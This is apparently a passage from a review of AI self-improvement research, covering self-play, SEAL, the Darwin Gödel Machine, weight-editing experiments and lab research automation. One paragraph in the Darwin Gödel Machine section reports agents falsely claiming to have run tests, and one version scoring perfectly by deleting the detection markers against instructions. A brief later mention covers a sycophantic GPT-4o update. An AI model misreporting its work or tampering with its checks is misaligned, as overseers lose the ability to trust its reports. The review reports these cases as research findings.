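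The paper's full title says that artificial general intelligence is "not near" without such methods, but Zenil is more cautious in the text. He gives no date or probability, and accepts that a neural network could learn to build and test explicit models without a separate symbolic component. He describes present systems as extraordinarily capable at producing proposals and increasingly capable with tools, but leaves open whether they can already test those proposals in a sufficiently general way. A language model that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failed prediction would meet the requirement.

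Its direct measurements don't settle the question for frontier systems either. They cover 26 versions of open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and test only how the models continue strings of digits. None of the models matched the guarantee of a reference predictor that favours short rules. Models from the same family also tended to depart from that class of rules in similar ways, which fits the concern that a judge may share the errors of the model it judges. Zenil treats this second result as exploratory.

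### Conditions for continued learning

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind is more optimistic about closed systems. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), he argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if three conditions hold:

- its feedback is informative enough and aligned with the goal;
- its experience is broad enough;
- it has enough capacity and resources.

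He suggests that a system working only in language could go far beyond its initial data by playing many "language games", each with its own rules and scoring.

Schaul and Zenil disagree less than this suggests, because they define "closed" differently. Schaul's system can contain rules and scoring programs as well as the agent, but nothing enters it from outside. AlphaZero and its rulebook would be closed by this definition, whereas Zenil counts chess self-play as open because the rules don't depend on the player's beliefs. Both hold that improvement requires good feedback. It remains disputed whether a system can keep its feedback sound while inventing new games and ways of scoring them.

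Liu, Qi and colleagues propose a different condition, using epiplexity to explain why existing self-play systems stop improving early. They argue that self-play levels off unless the learnable information in its tasks grows each round. Their version of epiplexity replaces the time limit T with two budgets, one for the model's parameters and one for its computation when answering. In *Position* (2026), the slides for their conference talk, they use this idea to explain why some proposers aim for a 50% success rate. Tasks that are too easy contain no new structure, and tasks that are too hard look like noise to the solver.

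A closed loop can generate hard problems for itself because many tasks are easier to create than to solve. A proposer that can multiply can choose 89 and 97 and pose the problem of factoring 8,633, for which it already has a reliable answer. AZR's abduction tasks work the same way, running a program forwards to get an output and then having the solver find an input that produces it. Solving such problems can give a model new structure to learn without new facts from outside. But the solver learns nothing if the problem is too hard, such as factoring a number hundreds of digits long.

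Liu and colleagues ran a companion to the coding experiment in which learnable information fluctuated during self-play. They used three Qwen models of different strength as proposers and measured how much solvers of various sizes could learn from the proposers' tasks. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information. The amount first rose and then fell as solver size increased, and the researchers attribute the fall to large models memorising the tasks instead of finding the patterns in them.

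The requirement that learnable information grow in every round may be stricter than necessary. A loop that offered the same amount of new structure each round would keep learning. It would stall only when the new tasks contained nothing that the current model both lacked and could learn. A fall in learnable information is therefore a warning sign, but a constant amount doesn't prove that learning has stopped.

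Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Improve the proposer and verifier along with the solver. A weak model can often set and check tasks for a stronger solver, but the tasks become trivial if only the solver improves. One option is to have the improved solver produce good solutions and then write questions to fit them.
- Increase the model's capacity as the tasks get richer, by adding parameters, using more of the existing ones or allowing longer reasoning.
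- Look for outside information. The proposer would use the solver's failures to decide what to search for, then write tasks that require the new material. SPICE, by contrast, draws on a fixed collection of documents.

Liu and colleagues didn't test any of these remedies in a full training run. Their advice to increase capacity also fits poorly with their own experiment, in which there was less for the largest solvers to learn. Searching for outside information means the loop is no longer closed, and they accept that self-play without such a search can draw only on the information already in the system.

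They acknowledge that closing the gap between setting tasks and solving them currently works only in subjects where answers are easy to check. They also say that measuring learnable information can't replace testing accuracy, since a model may pick up structure that doesn't help with the task. Searching for missing information is also difficult, because the model has to identify what information it lacks and turn that into a useful query.

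## Systems that change their own weights, code or training process

In most self-improvement loops, people still decide how the results are used to update the model's weights. The Absolute Zero Reasoner writes its own exercises, but engineers chose its training algorithm and settings, and the model can't change them. A few recent systems change the learner as well as its training material. Some choose their own training settings or rewrite the program that runs the model, and others directly change a network's weights.

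A better way of learning could speed up every later round, which is why this step attracts so much interest. But most random changes to a working program or network make it worse, so a change to the learner needs a test just as an answer does. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change their own criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. If a fixed outside evaluator provides the score, they call the process bounded self-refinement. By that definition, all the systems in this table are bounded:

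| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training notes and settings, and through them the weights | Training algorithm | Questions with known answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model's weights | Unit tests in coding benchmarks |
| ASI-Evolve | Designs, data and training methods for other models | The model that runs the search | Benchmark scores |
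| Direct weight editing | Selected weights | The rest of the network | Graded mathematics problems |

### A model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, which teaches a model to write its own fine-tuning data:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", such as lists of facts that follow from the passage.
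2. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that produced the best copy earns a reward, and the model trains to write more like it.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles.

| Material used for fine-tuning | Questions answered correctly |
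|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes from the SEAL-trained model | 47.0% |

Nearly half of the gain over the plain passage came from having notes at all, and the rest came from learning to write better ones. SEAL put the passage's facts into a form that fine-tuning could use, so it didn't have to produce new information about the world.

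MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a self-edit can also set the learning rate and the number of training passes. The model therefore partly configures its own training. Zweiger and colleagues tried this on visual puzzles that give a few examples of a hidden rule. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The result is limited because the researchers had picked puzzles that the small model could solve with the right settings, and tested it on only eight.

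In both experiments, the score depended on material that people supplied: SQuAD's questions and the puzzles' known solutions. Once trained, the model can write notes on a new passage without any questions, but it then gets no feedback on whether the notes helped.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that gives the model instructions and tools and determines when the model has finished. The harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own harness.

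Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" in the 2000s, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite was useful. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are useful. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads that agent's logs from failed tasks and proposes an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a weaker version may lead to a better one.

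Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements included finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents couldn't use their new skills to improve the next version. Scores rose less in this run, which is some evidence that the improvements built on one another.

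The underlying language model never changed, so the gains came from using its existing ability better. People wrote the first agent, chose the benchmarks and fixed the rules for selecting parents. The agents couldn't change those rules, although a fully self-modifying system presumably could.

One side experiment shows why researchers might want to keep agents from tampering with their own scoring. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't run. The researchers used markers in the logs to detect these false claims and set the system to reduce them. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to.

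### Searching for better training methods

ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies a similar search to building AI models. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, the system proposes changes to a model's design, data or training method, runs experiments to compare them, and uses the results to choose what to try next. A separate component turns each outcome into lessons for later rounds.

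ASI-Evolve's best-known result is a new design for attention, the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones. The design gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, compared with 0.34 for a human design. That gain is nearly three times as large, but New Atlas describes it as the system improving itself nearly three times faster. Neither figure measures speed, and the improvement was in models that ASI-Evolve designed, not in the model that ran the search. Part of such a small gain may also be luck, because the reported design is the best of many candidates.

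ASI-Evolve also starts with a good deal of human knowledge, which the researchers store in a "cognition base" and feed into every round. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas.

### Editing weights directly

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a language model can improve another network without training it. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, and forbade training loops. Astra traced a common failure, in which Qwen repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, to a pattern in the weights. It then changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

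According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on a Chinese technology site, Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights in Python and run Qwen up to 50 times on practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. Astra found a direction associated with repetition in the outputs of layers 15 and 19, and edited 131,072 weights in those layers to weaken it. The share of Qwen's answers to the mathematics test that hit the token limit then fell from 93% to 33.1%, and its score for following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

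In a control with Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, Astra could raise the MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This suggests that the edit to Qwen removed an obstacle to ability the model already had, much as amplification makes occasional successes routine. The edit also came from a far more capable model, so the experiment doesn't show a model teaching itself.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs but notes that their eight experiments provide evidence of varying strength. Some rest on thousands of trials, others on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

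### A 27B model that edited itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B do the same to its own weights. The model received a report on its failures, a Python workspace with all training functions blocked, and 3,000 practice math problems with reference answers. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times, to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems or to read its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

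In one session, the report showed that 80.5% of answers had hit a limit of 4,096 tokens, while 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it didn't know when to stop. It averaged its hidden states over 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones, and took the difference as a direction u of length 1. It then edited two output matrices in layer 8 by the rule

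W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W,

which reduces what each matrix writes along u by 5% and leaves everything else alone. Several edits to later layers had made the model worse, and it had dropped them. This one raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard that tested each edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two produced significant gains, to 61.3% and 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, gives the third edit's gain as 0.5 points and found no independent replication by 26 November.

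As the preprint says, accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but the gains didn't accumulate. Every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the 63.8% came from a single edit. Three edits that produce different gains, placed in random order, will be in ascending order one time in six, so the rise isn't strong evidence that the model was getting better at improving itself.

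The best edit raised just one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every layer that keeps a running summary of the text. A higher value makes older text fade from the summary faster, which could explain why fewer answers ran out of tokens. An engineer could have tried the same change without understanding the model's reasoning. More generally, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a useful weight edit may come from search rather than understanding.

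The model made the diagnosis, the edit and the decision to submit, but the loop was not fully closed because reference answers determined which answers counted as correct. A program can detect that an answer never finished without knowing the right answer, so a model could probably learn to stop sooner without reference answers. It would still need them to confirm that the answers it now finishes are right.

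Fan and colleagues also had the model repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one, found a value 1,397 times the median in layer 30, and capped extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the layer-30 matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%, so the model found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also changing healthy weights. Because an undamaged model did the diagnosis, the result doesn't show that a damaged model can repair itself.

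Smaller models failed at both tasks. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights, and the 9B model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues say the ability emerges with scale. These results fit that claim, but they come from one model family, with only one session per task for each of the smaller sizes.

Other tests of weight editing had mixed results. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks involving networks of up to 7 billion parameters. The best agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. The paper doesn't name Astra among the models tested, so these results don't directly contradict those of Takehi and colleagues.

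*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares editing weights directly with ordinary training. Finished edits by frontier models matched fine-tuning on the tasks tested. According to the paper, the method makes changes easier to read but not more accurate. An editor with only a task description and unlabelled inputs reached 93%, against 94% with labels. This is not clear evidence of learning without human-curated data, because the editor was again a stronger model whose own knowledge of the task replaced the labels.

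### Why most models don't learn from use

A deployed language model answers millions of questions without changing its weights. Many products still provide a form of learning from use by saving notes about a user or letting an agent store useful procedures, then adding these to later prompts. Chen and colleagues sort methods of adapting during use by how long their effects last. A revised answer lasts only for the task, and weight updates made for one session end with it, but changes to notes, tools or other parts of the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

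Changing the weights after every conversation is harder, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Suppose one weight w serves two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² for the old task and (w − 3)² for the new one. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3 and raises the old loss from 0 to 4. Training on both leaves w at 2, with a loss of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, and training can often find values that suit both tasks, but only if it still includes something that represents the old task. SEAL had no such protection, and El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that SEAL's performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as it applied new self-edits.

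Models also learn slowly from small amounts of text. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) lists three limits on current systems, one of which is the difficulty of acquiring knowledge from small, specialised collections after pretraining. A user may mention a fact only once, but Davidson and colleagues taught their models each invented fact in ten different wordings. SEAL's notes are one way to generate such variety, but testing each self-edit takes tens of seconds, according to the business site Inc. Russia. At 30 seconds each, one machine could test fewer than 3,000 a day.

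Storage is another obstacle. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 54 gigabytes, so keeping a separate full copy for every user is impractical. Giving each user a small add-on set of weights can reduce the storage needed. If all users share one changing model instead, one person's errors or sabotage can affect everyone, and the developer has to repeat its safety tests whenever the weights change.

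The hardest problem is knowing whether an answer was good. A user who leaves a conversation may have got what they wanted or given up. Ratings can mislead too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Learning from use works better when each action gets a quick and fairly clear response. The code editor Cursor described such a system in 2025. Its autocomplete model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor trains the model on these responses and releases new versions several times a day. It reported that one model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right. The training also relies on programmers' judgement, although nobody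 asks them to label anything. The weights change between releases rather than during use, so engineers can test each version before releasing it.

### How far laboratories have automated their research

An AI company that uses its models to develop their successors also runs a self-improvement loop, though the loop is slow and involves many people. Outsiders know about these loops mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

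In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra this way. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

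Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but they treat it as background rather than evidence. Code volume is a weak measure of research, since a thousand routine lines can matter less than one good choice of experiment. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so those models may have the same blind spots as Claude.

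Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the pace of development, which seems compatible with its finding that Claude led 26% of the work. If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have taken 74% of the original time, making development about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require cutting the time to 50%. This estimate is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and a share of the work isn't necessarily a share of the time.

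Nathan Lambert makes this kind of argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is that agents are good at optimising a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, while the best researchers balance many measures at once. Lambert compares the current excitement to that around AutoML, the automated search for network designs and settings, which was popular during his doctorate but never changed his job.

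He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, and uses Amdahl's law to illustrate them. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80% of the work can be done in parallel, ten agents make the project 3.6 times as fast, and a thousand make it just under 5 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than 5 times as fast. Lambert thinks the sequential part includes the judgement of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Similar agents also tend to propose similar ideas. A researcher may be able to direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He sees budgets as a smaller constraint, since people will continue to decide who gets expensive computing time.

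The law holds p fixed, but the laboratories are trying to change p. If models learn to choose experiments, not just run them, the sequential part shrinks and the ceiling rises. Lambert's case therefore depends on research judgement being much harder to automate than engineering. He gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure it in the essay.

Whether automation leads to runaway progress depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement f times as large. When f is below 1, the total is

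1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

times the original improvement. With f at 0.5, feedback doubles the first gain. With f at 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten, and at 1 or above the total has no limit. In Strozzi's self-training experiment, the second round's gain was 26% of the first on easier tasks and 55% on harder ones. A laboratory has far more ways to improve a model than that loop did, so its value could be quite different. It could also change over time, as easy improvements run out or better models find new ones.

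### Goals and judgements that people still supply

People chose the goal in each of these systems. Takehi and colleagues asked for better performance in mathematics, and Zweiger and colleagues decided to measure how well a model had learned a passage by having it answer questions from memory. The models then looked for ways to reach the goal, and sometimes found ones the researchers hadn't suggested.

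Chen and colleagues divide choosing a research direction into two parts: verification, which can take years for a line of research, and deciding what deserves evaluation. A stronger verifier doesn't help with the second part, because someone has to choose what the verifier should measure. ASI-Evolve could compare attention designs because people had already picked attention as the thing to improve and a benchmark as the measure of success.

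The survey also describes "scientific amnesia" in automated research, in which results improve from one project to the next but the system accumulates no knowledge about how to do research. A human researcher who has run a hundred failed experiments usually gets better at guessing which new ones will fail. ASI-Evolve tries to reproduce this by storing lessons, though its best-known result doesn't show how much they contribute.

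People also decide whether a changed system is fit to use. Fan and colleagues say that a person should confirm each new version a model makes of itself, after its safety and performance have been evaluated. Their tests covered mathematics and images, so they can't show whether an edit that stops a model from repeating itself also changes which requests it refuses.
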